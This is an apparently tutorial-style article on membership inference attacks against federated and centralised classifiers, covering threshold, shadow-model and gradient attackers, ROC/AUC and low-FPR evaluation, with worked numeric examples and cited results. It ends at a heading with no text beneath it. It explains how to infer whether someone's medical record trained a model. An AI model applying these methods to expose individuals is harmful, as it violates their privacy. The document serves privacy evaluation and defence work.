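# Membership inference attacks on federated learning models: threshold, logistic-regression and neural-network attackers compared by ROC and AUC

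## What is a membership inference attack, and what is federated learning?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Federated learning lets several organisations, or many phones, train one model together while each keeps its own records. Organisations usually adopt it for privacy, and membership inference is a simple test of how much privacy they get.

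Knowing that someone's record was used to train a model can reveal something private about them. Four American cancer centres now train shared models on their patients' records, and Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes a planned model for identifying which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiation. The records are de-identified (stripped of names and similar details) and cover more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber, another of the four. If every record used to train such a model came from someone with advanced cancer, then showing that a person's record was used would show that the person has advanced cancer. De-identification gives little protection here, because the attacker already has the person's record, perhaps from an insurer's file, and wants to know only whether it was used in training.

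A membership inference attack is most useful when the attacker's copy of a person's data lacks the diagnosis, as a bare genome does. Geneticists encountered this problem first. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, could detect one person's DNA in a pooled sample even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace the idea of membership inference to that result.

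Many medical models train on data from both patients and healthy people, so learning that someone is in the training set changes the probability that they have the disease but doesn't prove it. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) starts from an estimate of 286,664 new cancer cases in Spain in 2024, which puts a random resident's chance of cancer at about 0.6%. If half the people in a training set have cancer, learning for certain that someone is a member raises that person's estimated chance from 0.6% to 50%.

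### The attack as a game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack as a game between a referee and an attacker:

1. The referee draws a number of records at random from some population and trains a model on them.
2. The referee flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the referee picks one of the training records, a member. On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the same population, which is almost certainly a non-member.
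4. The attacker receives this one record, access to the model, the size of the training set and knowledge of the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so Yeom and colleagues score an attacker by its advantage, which is twice its chance of winning, minus one. This equals the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attacker calls members, minus the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it calls members. An attacker that flags 70% of members and 50% of non-members wins 60% of games and has an advantage of 0.2.

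The phrase "from the same population" means that a record is equally likely to turn up on heads and on tails, so any advantage the attacker has must come from the model. If an experimenter takes members from one hospital and non-members from another, an attacker could win by recognising the hospital, and the score would not measure what the model leaks. This risk is higher in federated experiments than in most, because the data holders' records often differ. Experimenters also have to specify whether the attacker must identify records in anybody's training data or only in one particular participant's. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes a red-team exercise, run by the US standards institute NIST, that posed the narrower question.

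Attackers usually output a score rather than a yes or no. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) treat an attack as a membership score, which is higher for examples more likely to be members, and a cut-off that turns the score into a yes or no. The ROC curve shows how well the score separates members from non-members across all possible cut-offs, and the AUC summarises the curve in one number.

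### What a classifier gives away

The usual target is a classifier, a model that takes in a record and returns one probability for each possible class. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, who first brought the attack to such models, worked from these probabilities and the record's true class. Attackers commonly boil the probabilities down to one of three numbers:

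- the confidence, here the probability that the model gives to the true class;
- the loss, which is the model's error on the record, computed as −ln(probability of the true class);
- the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over all the classes, which is low when the probability piles up on one class and high when it is spread out.

Here are three invented records for a classifier with four classes, where the second class is the right answer each time.

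| Record | Probabilities for the four classes | Confidence in true class | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, **0.95**, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.15, **0.60**, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| C | 0.95, **0.02**, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.25 |

Record A looks most like a member by every measure. Confidence and loss rank records in the same order, since one is a function of the other. Entropy can rank them differently because it ignores the true class. The model is confidently wrong about record C, but C has the same entropy as A, so an attacker using only entropy would classify C as a member, while one using loss would not.

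### Why training leaves a trace

The training program takes a batch of records, computes the loss on them, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower it. It usually passes over the whole training set many times, so it lowers members' losses directly and repeatedly. A non-member's loss falls only to the extent that the record resembles the members. When the gap between members' and non-members' losses grows large, the model is overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of its training records that don't carry over to new ones.

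Yeom and colleagues prove that this gap equals the advantage of an attacker who calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attacker's TPR is the model's accuracy on its training data and the FPR is its accuracy on fresh data, so the advantage is the difference between them. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that predicted hospital patients' main procedure from Texas discharge records. The model was right on 66.8% of training records and 51.7% of fresh ones, which gives this crude attacker an advantage of 0.15, or about 58% of games won.

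The probabilities reveal more about membership than whether the prediction is correct. Shokri and colleagues also attacked a model that sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles and was 99.9% accurate on training records and 65.9% accurate on new ones. If an attacker called every correctly classified record a member, about 60% of those calls would be right. The researchers' attack used the full set of probabilities, and 93.5% of its member calls were right. On a version of the model that they trained themselves, limiting the output to the predicted class reduced this share from 87% to 60%, about what the simple rule would achieve.

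When the same shopping records were sorted into only two styles, the accuracy gap shrank to 1.5 points and the attack was right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) found that an image classifier's scores for members and non-members moved apart as the accuracy gap widened during training. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), the accuracy of most attacks also rises with that gap.

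Overfitting is not the only thing that determines how much a model leaks. In the shopping experiments, one model that Shokri and colleagues trained on Google's service leaked more than one trained on Amazon's, even though its accuracy gap was 34 points and the Amazon model's was about 50. They conclude that a model's type and structure matter too. An average gap can also hide the exposure of individual records. Khalil and colleagues looked at models that generalise well and found that the records still exposed were often outliers, noisy or far from the typical member of their class. The models have probably memorised these records, adapting their weights to each one because no general pattern covers it. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training procedure that produces a model of nearly normal accuracy from which an accomplice can determine membership almost perfectly. Because it requires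 a malicious trainer, the result is weak evidence about ordinary models, but it proves that overfitting, though sufficient for the attack, is not necessary, so good accuracy on fresh data does not prove that a model protects privacy.

### Black-box access, white-box access and shadow models

An attacker with black-box access can only submit records to the model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself, including its weights and every intermediate value it computes. Hu and colleagues consider a successful black-box attack more dangerous because it requires so little access.

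Either kind of attacker has to be calibrated to its target, because a loss of 0.05 may be typical of members for one model and of members and non-members alike for another. But the attacker has no list of known members to calibrate against. Shokri and colleagues worked around this with shadow models. The attacker collects data resembling the target's training data, trains a model of the same kind on one part of it, and holds out the rest. It then runs both parts through this shadow model, learns how the outputs for members differ from those for non-members, and applies what it has learned to the target.

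The method depends on how well the shadow models imitate the target. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models per data set, whereas the attacker in *ML-Leaks* (2018) uses only one. The data used to train the shadow models matter more than their number. Against the Google-trained shopping model, the attack's calls were right 93.5% of the time when the shadow models were trained on real data, 89.6% with synthetic records found by querying the target, and 79.5% with records made up from the overall frequency of each purchase. In the NIST exercise, attackers had at most 95 possibly relevant records for each participant, which de Carvalho Bertoli judged far too few for reliable shadow models. Instead of shadow models, the attacker used a participant who colluded and whose members the attacker therefore knew.

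### Federated averaging, step by step

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and its basic algorithm, federated averaging. If three hospitals with 500, 300 and 200 patient records train a model this way, the hospitals are the clients, and a server coordinates them without holding any patient data.

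The server first sends the current model, called the global model, to all three hospitals. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records. With five passes over the data in batches of ten records, the first hospital makes 250 small corrections to its copy, the second 150 and the third 100. The three copies, now called client models, differ from one another, and each hospital sends its copy back to the server.

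The server averages them weight by weight, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of records:

new global weight = 0.5 × (first) + 0.3 × (second) + 0.2 × (third)

Suppose a weight was 0.40 when the server sent out the model, and the three clients returned it as 0.50, 0.30 and 0.60. Its new value is (0.5 × 0.50) + (0.3 × 0.30) + (0.2 × 0.60) = 0.46. The server does the same for every other weight and sends out the updated model, and the next round begins. Training can take from a few dozen to a few thousand rounds. When the clients are phones, the server picks a random fraction of them for each round. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, call this the cross-device setting, and they call training among a few large participants, such as hospitals, cross-silo.

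McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but it beat both of them on the full training set when they had started from the same weights. This is why every round of federated learning starts with a common global model. McMahan and colleagues also note that such models start to overfit their local data after roughly 20 passes over 600 images. So between averaging steps, each client model can develop the overfitting that separates members from non-members, and it trains on much less data than the federation holds as a whole. In the NIST exercise, each record described a soybean plant by 125,767 gene variants, and de Carvalho Bertoli expected severe overfitting because there were so few records compared with variants.

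The raw records never leave the hospitals, but the models travel in both directions every round. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. That's correct, but even an update that has lost most of that information can reveal whether one person's record was present, because the answer is a single yes or no. They acknowledge that attacks on updates remain possible, and suggest adding stronger guarantees such as differential privacy, a proven limit on how much any one record can change what training reveals.

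The cancer centres' arrangement follows the same pattern. Fred Hutch says each centre will train on roughly 70% of its records, return the weights for merging, and later test the merged model on the remaining 30%. In the game's terms, the 70% are members and the 30% are non-members from the same hospitals. The server and the other centres have white-box access because they hold the models, and they get a new version every round.

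A membership inference attacker needs a rule for deciding, from what it measures, whether a record was in the training data. A threshold attacker calls a record a member when one measured quantity passes a cut-off, for example when the record's loss is low enough. A logistic-regression attacker trains a linear classifier, for example on shadow-model outputs, to combine several measured quantities into one membership score. An MLP attacker trains a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) for the same job, so it can learn non-linear rules. Shokri and colleagues used one with a single hidden layer of 64 units.

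## How do the ROC curve and AUC measure an attacker?

Threshold, logistic-regression and MLP attackers all give each record a membership score. For a threshold attacker that uses the loss, the score is the loss with its sign reversed. An experimenter who knows which records the model trained on can therefore evaluate all three by how well their scores separate members from non-members.

### Building a ROC curve by hand

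In an invented example with ten records, the five members have losses of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 1.20, and the five non-members have losses of 0.04, 0.30, 0.60, 1.50 and 2.50. The attacker picks a cut-off and labels every record with a loss at or below it as a member. If the cut-off is below 0.02, the attacker labels no records as members, so the TPR and FPR are both zero. As the cut-off rises, each member it reaches adds 0.2 to the TPR and each non-member adds 0.2 to the FPR.

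| Cut-off on the loss | Record just passed | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.02 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | member | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | non-member | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | member | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | member | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.4** |
| 0.30 | non-member | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | member | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| 0.60 | non-member | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.20 | member | 1.0 | 0.6 | **0.4** |
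| 1.50 | non-member | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.50 | non-member | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The ROC curve plots each row as a point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis, and joins the points in order. The curve rises in steps from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, going up at each member and right at each non-member. An attacker that guesses at random flags about the same share of members as of non-members, so its curve runs close to the diagonal. A perfect attacker's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

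The ROC curve covers every possible cut-off, but it doesn't show how an attacker who doesn't know which records are members would choose one. It also doesn't depend on the ratio of members to non-members in the test, because the TPR is a share of members and the FPR is a share of non-members.

### AUC as a count of correctly ordered pairs

The AUC is the area under this staircase. Each non-member adds one step to the right, and so one column 0.2 wide. The column's height is the TPR at that step, which is the share of members with a lower loss than that non-member. From left to right, the heights are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, so the area is 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72.

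Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the five members with each of the five non-members makes 25 pairs. One member ranks above the non-member with a loss of 0.04, and three, four, five and five members rank above the other non-members. That makes 18 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, or 0.72. The AUC is therefore the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

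Hanley and McNeil (1982) made this interpretation standard in medicine with *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, which they wrote to give radiologists an intuitive meaning for the area. They point out that the interpretation requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. When a member and a non-member have the same score, the pair counts as half. In their worked example, a reader rated 109 scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", which produced many ties, and the AUC was 0.893.

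Ties are also common in membership inference, because some attackers give only a yes or no. Such an attacker has a single point on the graph, and joining that point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. The crude attacker from the Texas hospital example, whose advantage was 0.15, therefore has an AUC of about 0.58.

The ROC curve and AUC depend only on the order of the scores. An attacker who uses the confidence instead of the loss therefore gets an identical curve, and the AUC would not change if the lowest member loss were a thousand times smaller. This lets an experimenter compare a loss with the output of a neural network, even though their scales are very different. It also means that the AUC doesn't show where to set the cut-off. To raise the AUC, an attacker has to reorder the records, for example by accounting for how hard each one is to classify.

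A curve below the diagonal means that non-members tend to score higher than members. Its AUC is under 0.5, and reversing the ranking changes the AUC to one minus that value, so the ten records ranked backwards would give 0.28. For this reason *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, which uses ROC curves to judge gene-expression measurements, takes the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC as a measurement's performance. In membership inference that is fair only if the attacker could know the right direction in advance, for instance from shadow models. An experimenter who picks the better direction after seeing the true membership labels will never report a value under 0.5, and will make even a useless attacker look slightly successful. In a small test, a value just under 0.5 is usually due to chance.

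### Advantage and balanced accuracy

When an attacker can use different cut-offs, researchers usually report its largest advantage, which is the greatest height of the curve above the diagonal. In the example it is 0.4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members the attacker flags and the share of non-members it clears. It equals (1 + advantage)/2, here 0.7, which is also the attacker's chance of winning the coin-flip game. Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute when members are rare, because if one candidate in 100 is a member, an attacker that flags no one is right 99% of the time.

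Three cut-offs reach the advantage of 0.4 in the example. At 0.10 the attacker finds three members and wrongly accuses one non-member, while at 1.20 it finds all five members and wrongly accuses three non-members. Both cut-offs have the same balanced accuracy. Carlini and colleagues object to that measure partly for this reason, since an attacker can often tolerate missing members but loses credibility with every false accusation.

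The largest advantage and the AUC can also give different results for which of two models leaks more. Novak and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, trained two models on SST-2, a standard set of texts labelled by positive or negative sentiment. The training was centralised, with all the data in one place, rather than federated. The models under attack were DistilBERT, a compact language model, and a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. The attacker in both cases used the loss alone.

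| Model under attack | Accuracy on held-out text | Attack AUC | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 94.7% | **0.580** | 0.137 |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% | 0.562 | **0.170** |

Across all member/non-member pairs, the loss ranked the member ahead slightly more often for DistilBERT, but the best single cut-off worked better against the logistic regression. The two measures still ordered the models differently after Novak and Abusaqer changed the training to reduce leakage. They put a stronger penalty on large weights in the logistic regression and trained DistilBERT for two passes over the data instead of three. The AUC fell to 0.565 for DistilBERT and 0.539 for the logistic regression, and the advantage fell to 0.117 and 0.133, respectively.

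For the original logistic regression, the attacker's AUC is 0.562 when it uses the full ranking. If it kept only a yes or no at the best cut-off, its AUC would be higher, at (1 + 0.170)/2 = 0.585. So among records on the same side of that cut-off, the loss must have ordered members and non-members slightly worse than chance.

Both models probably leak less than these numbers indicate. The members came from SST-2's training split and the non-members from its validation split, and the validation texts seem harder. The logistic regression had an average loss of 0.31 on its members and 0.46 on the validation texts, but only 0.35 on a fifth of the training split that Novak and Abusaqer had held out. DistilBERT's average losses on the same three sets were 0.05, 0.45 and 0.23. The held-out texts are non-members too, so some of the loss gap that the attacker exploited comes from the choice of non-members.

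### Equal AUCs, crossing curves

Suppose a rival attacker scores the same ten records with some other measurement. Its ranking, from most to least suspicious, is three members, three non-members, a member, a non-member, a member and a non-member. The top three members each outrank all five non-members, the fourth outranks two and the last outranks one. That is again 18 pairs, so the rival's AUC is also 0.72. But the highest TPR that each attacker can reach at a given FPR is quite different:

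| FPR | Loss attacker's TPR | Rival's TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rival can identify three of the five members with no false positives, while the loss attacker can identify only one. The loss attacker does better when two or three false positives are allowed among the five non-members. The rival clearly poses the greater risk of exposing individuals, but the AUC does not show this.

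Real attackers differ in the same way. Carlini and colleagues used the loss to attack an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be surest of membership, only 48% were members, while all of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members. The attack could therefore reliably identify some non-members but not members, and its curve was no better than the diagonal at any FPR below 20%.

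Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, report two white-box attackers with the same AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10. Both use gradients, the adjustments to the model's weights that a record would cause in training. The simpler attacker scores a record by the size of its gradient. ImpMIA searches for the mixture of candidate records' gradients that best reproduces the model's weights, and gives a high score to records that contribute a lot to the mixture. At an FPR of 0.01%, the simpler attacker found 0.11% of members and ImpMIA found 2.76%. With 25,000 members and 55,000 non-members, that is about 28 members against 690, and each attacker wrongly flagged five or six non-members. Some of the 0.81 may reflect recognising a different kind of picture, since 50,000 of the non-members came from other image collections. That weakens the AUC as a measure of leakage, but the two attackers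 still had equal AUCs while one found 25 times as many members at this FPR.

An attacker with a higher AUC can be the weaker one at low FPRs. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) compared a threshold attacker, which uses one cut-off for all records, with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). LiRA judges each record against the outputs of many shadow models. Its "offline" form takes less computation and uses only shadow models trained without the record. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the threshold attacker had an AUC of 0.600 and offline LiRA 0.556. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold attacker found 0.097% of members, about the same as random guessing, while offline LiRA found 3.26%.

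### Looking at the left edge of the curve

Because of these examples, many researchers now report the TPR at a fixed low FPR. The experimenter sets the cut-off so that, say, only 0.1% of non-members score above it, and reports the share of members that do. Random guessing gives a TPR equal to the FPR, so a TPR of 3.26% at an FPR of 0.1% is about 33 times the TPR of random guessing.

On a linear plot ten centimetres wide, FPRs from 0 to 0.1% take up only a tenth of a millimetre. Carlini and colleagues recommend logarithmic scales on both axes. Each tenfold increase then covers the same distance, so the stretch from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the stretch from 10% to 100%. Random guessing still appears as a straight diagonal, and an attacker whose TPR is ten times its FPR lies one tenfold step above it. However, the area under the curve on a logarithmic plot no longer equals the AUC, so a curve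 that looks far above the diagonal may still have an AUC close to 0.5.

Measuring the TPR at a low FPR also requires many non-members. With 60 non-members, one false accusation is already an FPR of 1.7%, so a small hospital that held out 60 records couldn't measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. In *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.82 in a pilot test with 300 member and 300 non-member images. That is enough images for a rough AUC, but one false accusation is still an FPR of 0.33%. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% alongside the AUC if the test is large enough for reliable estimates.

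Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to some low FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026) argues that it is more stable than the TPR at one FPR. In the ten-record example, the area up to an FPR of 0.2 is 0.04 for the loss attacker, 0.12 for the rival and 0.02 for the diagonal. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) reports the same quantity as "truncated AUC". In its experiments, attackers have no training data for some of the target model's classes. At low FPRs, an attacker based on quantile regression performed best on every data set. By full AUC, the results were mixed, and RMIA, a refinement of LiRA, performed best on CIFAR-10.

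### How often is an accusation right?

TPR and FPR describe what happens to members and to non-members separately. Someone who receives an accusation wants to know something else: given that the attacker has called this record a member, how likely is it to be one? That is the attacker's precision, and it depends on the base rate, the share of members among the candidates the attacker examines:

precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

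If an attacker with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 1% examines 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 are members, it flags 30 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 30 of the 129 candidates it flags are members, or about 23%. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, 97% of the candidates it flags would be members.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that the balanced test is unrealistic in most cases where revealing membership would harm someone. Their example is a model trained on patients whom a hospital admitted with symptoms during an epidemic, where the non-members are everybody else in the city. They write the precision as TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR), where γ is the number of non-members per member, so an accusation is more likely right than wrong only if the TPR is more than γ times the FPR. With 99 non-members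 per member, the FPR has to be below about 1%, because the TPR can't exceed 100%. The rest of the ROC curve is useless for accusing individuals, but it covers 99% of the width over which the AUC is computed.

Advantage has the same weakness. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a theoretical case where the attacker's advantage is 0.98, nearly perfect, at an FPR of 1%. With 100 non-members per member, about half of the records the attacker labels as members are non-members.

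Some attacks remain harmful even when the base rate is skewed. Jayaraman and colleagues also built an attacker that combines the loss with a check on whether small random changes to the record raise it. They tested it against a model trained on shopping records, using equal numbers of members and non-members. At its most precise setting, 98% of the records it labelled as members were members, although its advantage was only 0.001. The plain loss attacker reached an advantage of 0.62 but a precision of only 73%. With ten non-members per member, the combined attacker's best precision was still 97.5%, though it identified only roughly one member in a thousand. The target was heavily overfitted, with perfect accuracy on its training records and 71% on new ones, so a better-trained model would probably expose fewer people.

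Jebreel and Sánchez tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with several standard measures against overfitting. They used the stronger "online" form of LiRA, which has shadow models trained both with and without each record, and aimed for an FPR of 0.001%. When they set the cut-off using the target's own list of members, which a real attacker wouldn't have, there were no false positives, and precision was 100% at any base rate. When they set the cut-off from shadow models instead, the FPR averaged 0.033%, and precision was 91% with one member in ten candidates and 67% with one in 100. Results varied widely between target models, so an attacker couldn't count on even these figures.

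The base rate depends on what the attacker already knows about the person. The four cancer centres plan to train on roughly 70% of their records, so if an attacker knows that a patient's record is in one centre's collection, the base rate is about 70%. At that base rate, the attacker with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 1% would be right in about 99% of its accusations, compared with 23% when one candidate in 100 is a member.

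## How does a threshold attacker decide who was in the training data?

In Yeom and colleagues' loss-threshold attack, the attacker submits a record to the model and computes the record's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. If the loss is below the model's average loss on its training data, the attacker calls the record a member. Developers often publish that average, so the attacker needs one query per record and no shadow models.

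### The average training loss as a cut-off

In the ten-record example from the previous section, the members' losses average 0.354. Three members (0.02, 0.05 and 0.10) and two non-members (0.04 and 0.30) fall below that value, so using it as the cut-off gives a TPR of 0.6, an FPR of 0.4 and an advantage of 0.2, half of what the best cut-off gives. Most of the shortfall comes from one member with a loss of 1.20. The other four members average 0.14, and a cut-off there would give the full advantage of 0.4. An average is sensitive to a few hard records, and the attacker can't correct for them without knowing the individual losses.

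The idea has better support for models that predict a number, such as a drug dose. Yeom and colleagues assume that such a model's errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of σ_S on its training records and a larger σ_D on new ones. If σ_D is twice σ_S, the best attacker has an advantage of 0.32, and an attacker who knows only σ_S and uses it as the cut-off still gets 0.30. On real data, the σ_S cut-off sometimes beat the theoretically best one because the training errors bunched more tightly around zero than they would in a bell curve. For classifiers, they replaced σ_S with the average training loss and tested this cut-off because they had no proof that it would work.

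They trained image classifiers on three standard data sets and tested the attack on each, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The attacker found more than 99% of members (the true positive rate, or TPR) in all three cases, but its precision varied widely. The last column can be calculated from the precision and the TPR.

| Data set | Precision of the average-loss attacker | Precision of Shokri and colleagues' attacker | Average-loss attacker's FPR |
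|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50.5% | 51.7% | about 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 69.4% | 72–74% | about 44% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 87.4% | over 99% | about 14% |

Yeom and colleagues describe their attack's precision as only slightly lower than that of an attack that needs hundreds of shadow models, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, their average-loss attacker wrongly labels about 14% of non-members as members, compared with about 1% at most for the shadow-model attacker. On the digits, the average-loss attacker labels almost every record as a member.

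### How the advantage relates to the gap in loss

Yeom and colleagues also prove a theorem about a slightly different attacker, which uses the loss as a probability instead of comparing it with a cut-off. Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B. The attacker calls a record a non-member with probability loss/B, and otherwise calls it a member. It therefore clears non-members at an average rate of (their average loss)/B and members at a rate of (their average loss)/B. The difference between these two rates is its advantage:

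advantage = (average loss on fresh records − average loss on training records) / B

In the ten-record example, the non-members' losses average 0.988. With B set to 2.5, the largest loss in the example, the advantage is (0.988 − 0.354)/2.5, or about 0.25. If the loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then B is 1 and the advantage equals the accuracy gap, as in the first section.

The theorem doesn't cover the attacker that uses the average training loss as a cut-off. It also doesn't strictly apply to the loss −ln p, which has no upper limit because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. One record with a loss of 25 would raise B to 25 and shrink the guaranteed advantage in the example to about 0.025, even though the other records would be as exposed as before.

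The theorem describes what one simple attacker gains, and a better attacker can gain more. Khalil and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network in several ways and attacked it with thresholds on the loss and the entropy. Dropout, in the second row, switches off random parts of the network during training. Label smoothing trains the model toward less than full confidence in the true class.

| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy gap (points) | Largest advantage (points) | AUC |
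|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.97% | 87.91% | 12.1 | 22.1 | 0.603 |
| Penalty on large weights, plus dropout | 99.85% | 91.78% | 8.1 | 15.4 | 0.560 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99% | 86.47% | 13.5 | 37.0 | 0.673 |

On the first two models, the threshold attackers did nearly twice as well as an attacker who checks only whether the prediction is right. On the third, they did almost three times as well. Label smoothing barely changed the accuracy gap, but it raised the advantage by 15 points. Khalil and colleagues suggest that the smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's predictions for its training records.

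The gap in loss is often more informative than the gap in accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy gap of only six points, but its average loss was 71 times higher on new images than on training images. With stronger measures against overfitting, the ratio fell to 1.9, accuracy on new images rose slightly, and every form of LiRA they tried found far fewer members. They propose this ratio as a quick way to check for leakage without running an attack.

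### Other quantities to threshold

To compute the loss, an attacker must know the record's true class. *ML-Leaks* points out that the true class can be hard to obtain, for example with biomedical data, and replaces the loss with the highest probability the model gives to any class. Like entropy, this measure doesn't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one, as record C in the first section showed.

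Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, changed the entropy formula to fix this. Writing p_y for the probability of the true class and pᵢ for the others, they define:

modified entropy = −(1 − p_y) ln p_y − Σ pᵢ ln(1 − pᵢ), summing over the wrong classes

It falls as the probability of the true class rises, and it rises with the probability of any wrong class. For the three invented records from the first section:

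| Record | Confidence in true class | Highest probability | Entropy | Loss | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.91 | 6.68 |

Modified entropy ranks these records in the same order as the loss. This is always true with two classes because the formula reduces to −2(1 − p_y) ln p_y, which depends only on the confidence. With more classes, it also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. For record B, the model assigns 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 to the wrong classes. If it assigned all 0.40 to one wrong class, the loss would stay the same but the modified entropy would rise from 0.26 to 0.41.

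Song and Mittal tested the four signals on models with no privacy protection, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The table shows how often each attacker was right.

| Model's task | Prediction correct or not | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping styles (100 classes) | 59.5% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Texas hospital procedures | 64.4% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% |
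| Location check-ins | 68.7% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 58.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |

Using the true class helps the attacker a lot on the hospital and location models, which are often wrong on new records. Modified entropy beats plain entropy in every case, but it clearly beats confidence only on the location data. An attacker who already uses the loss therefore gains little by switching to modified entropy.

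### Setting the cut-off

An attacker who doesn't know the average training loss can set a cut-off using only queries to the target, as *ML-Leaks* describes. The attacker submits 1,000 random records, such as images with random pixels. These are almost certainly non-members, so the attacker sets the cut-off at a level that only the top 10% of them exceed. This method worked well on most of the paper's data sets but poorly on some, including a shopping data set with ten classes. No fixed cut-off, such as a highest probability above 50%, worked on every data set.

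Song and Mittal instead use a shadow model and set a separate cut-off for each class. A model may be more confident about common classes than rare ones, so the same confidence can be typical of members in one class and of non-members in another. For each class, the attacker picks the cut-off that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members. On the Texas hospital model, this raised the confidence attacker's accuracy from 64.7% to 67.8%.

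Carlini and colleagues, however, found that using a separate cut-off for each class raised the AUC by about two points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but improved neither balanced accuracy nor the TPR at low FPRs. The benefit may have been limited partly because both data sets have equal numbers of images in every class.

Even simple thresholds can expose a weak defence. MemGuard adds noise to a model's probabilities to confuse neural-network attackers. Its designers reported that attackers were right about 50% of the time on the location and hospital models. Song and Mittal's thresholds were right 69.1% of the time on the defended location model and 74.2% on the defended hospital model. An attacker who only checked whether the prediction was correct did almost as well on the location model and equally well on the hospital model. MemGuard can't stop that attacker because its noise doesn't change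 which class the model predicts.

### Why one cut-off for all records fails

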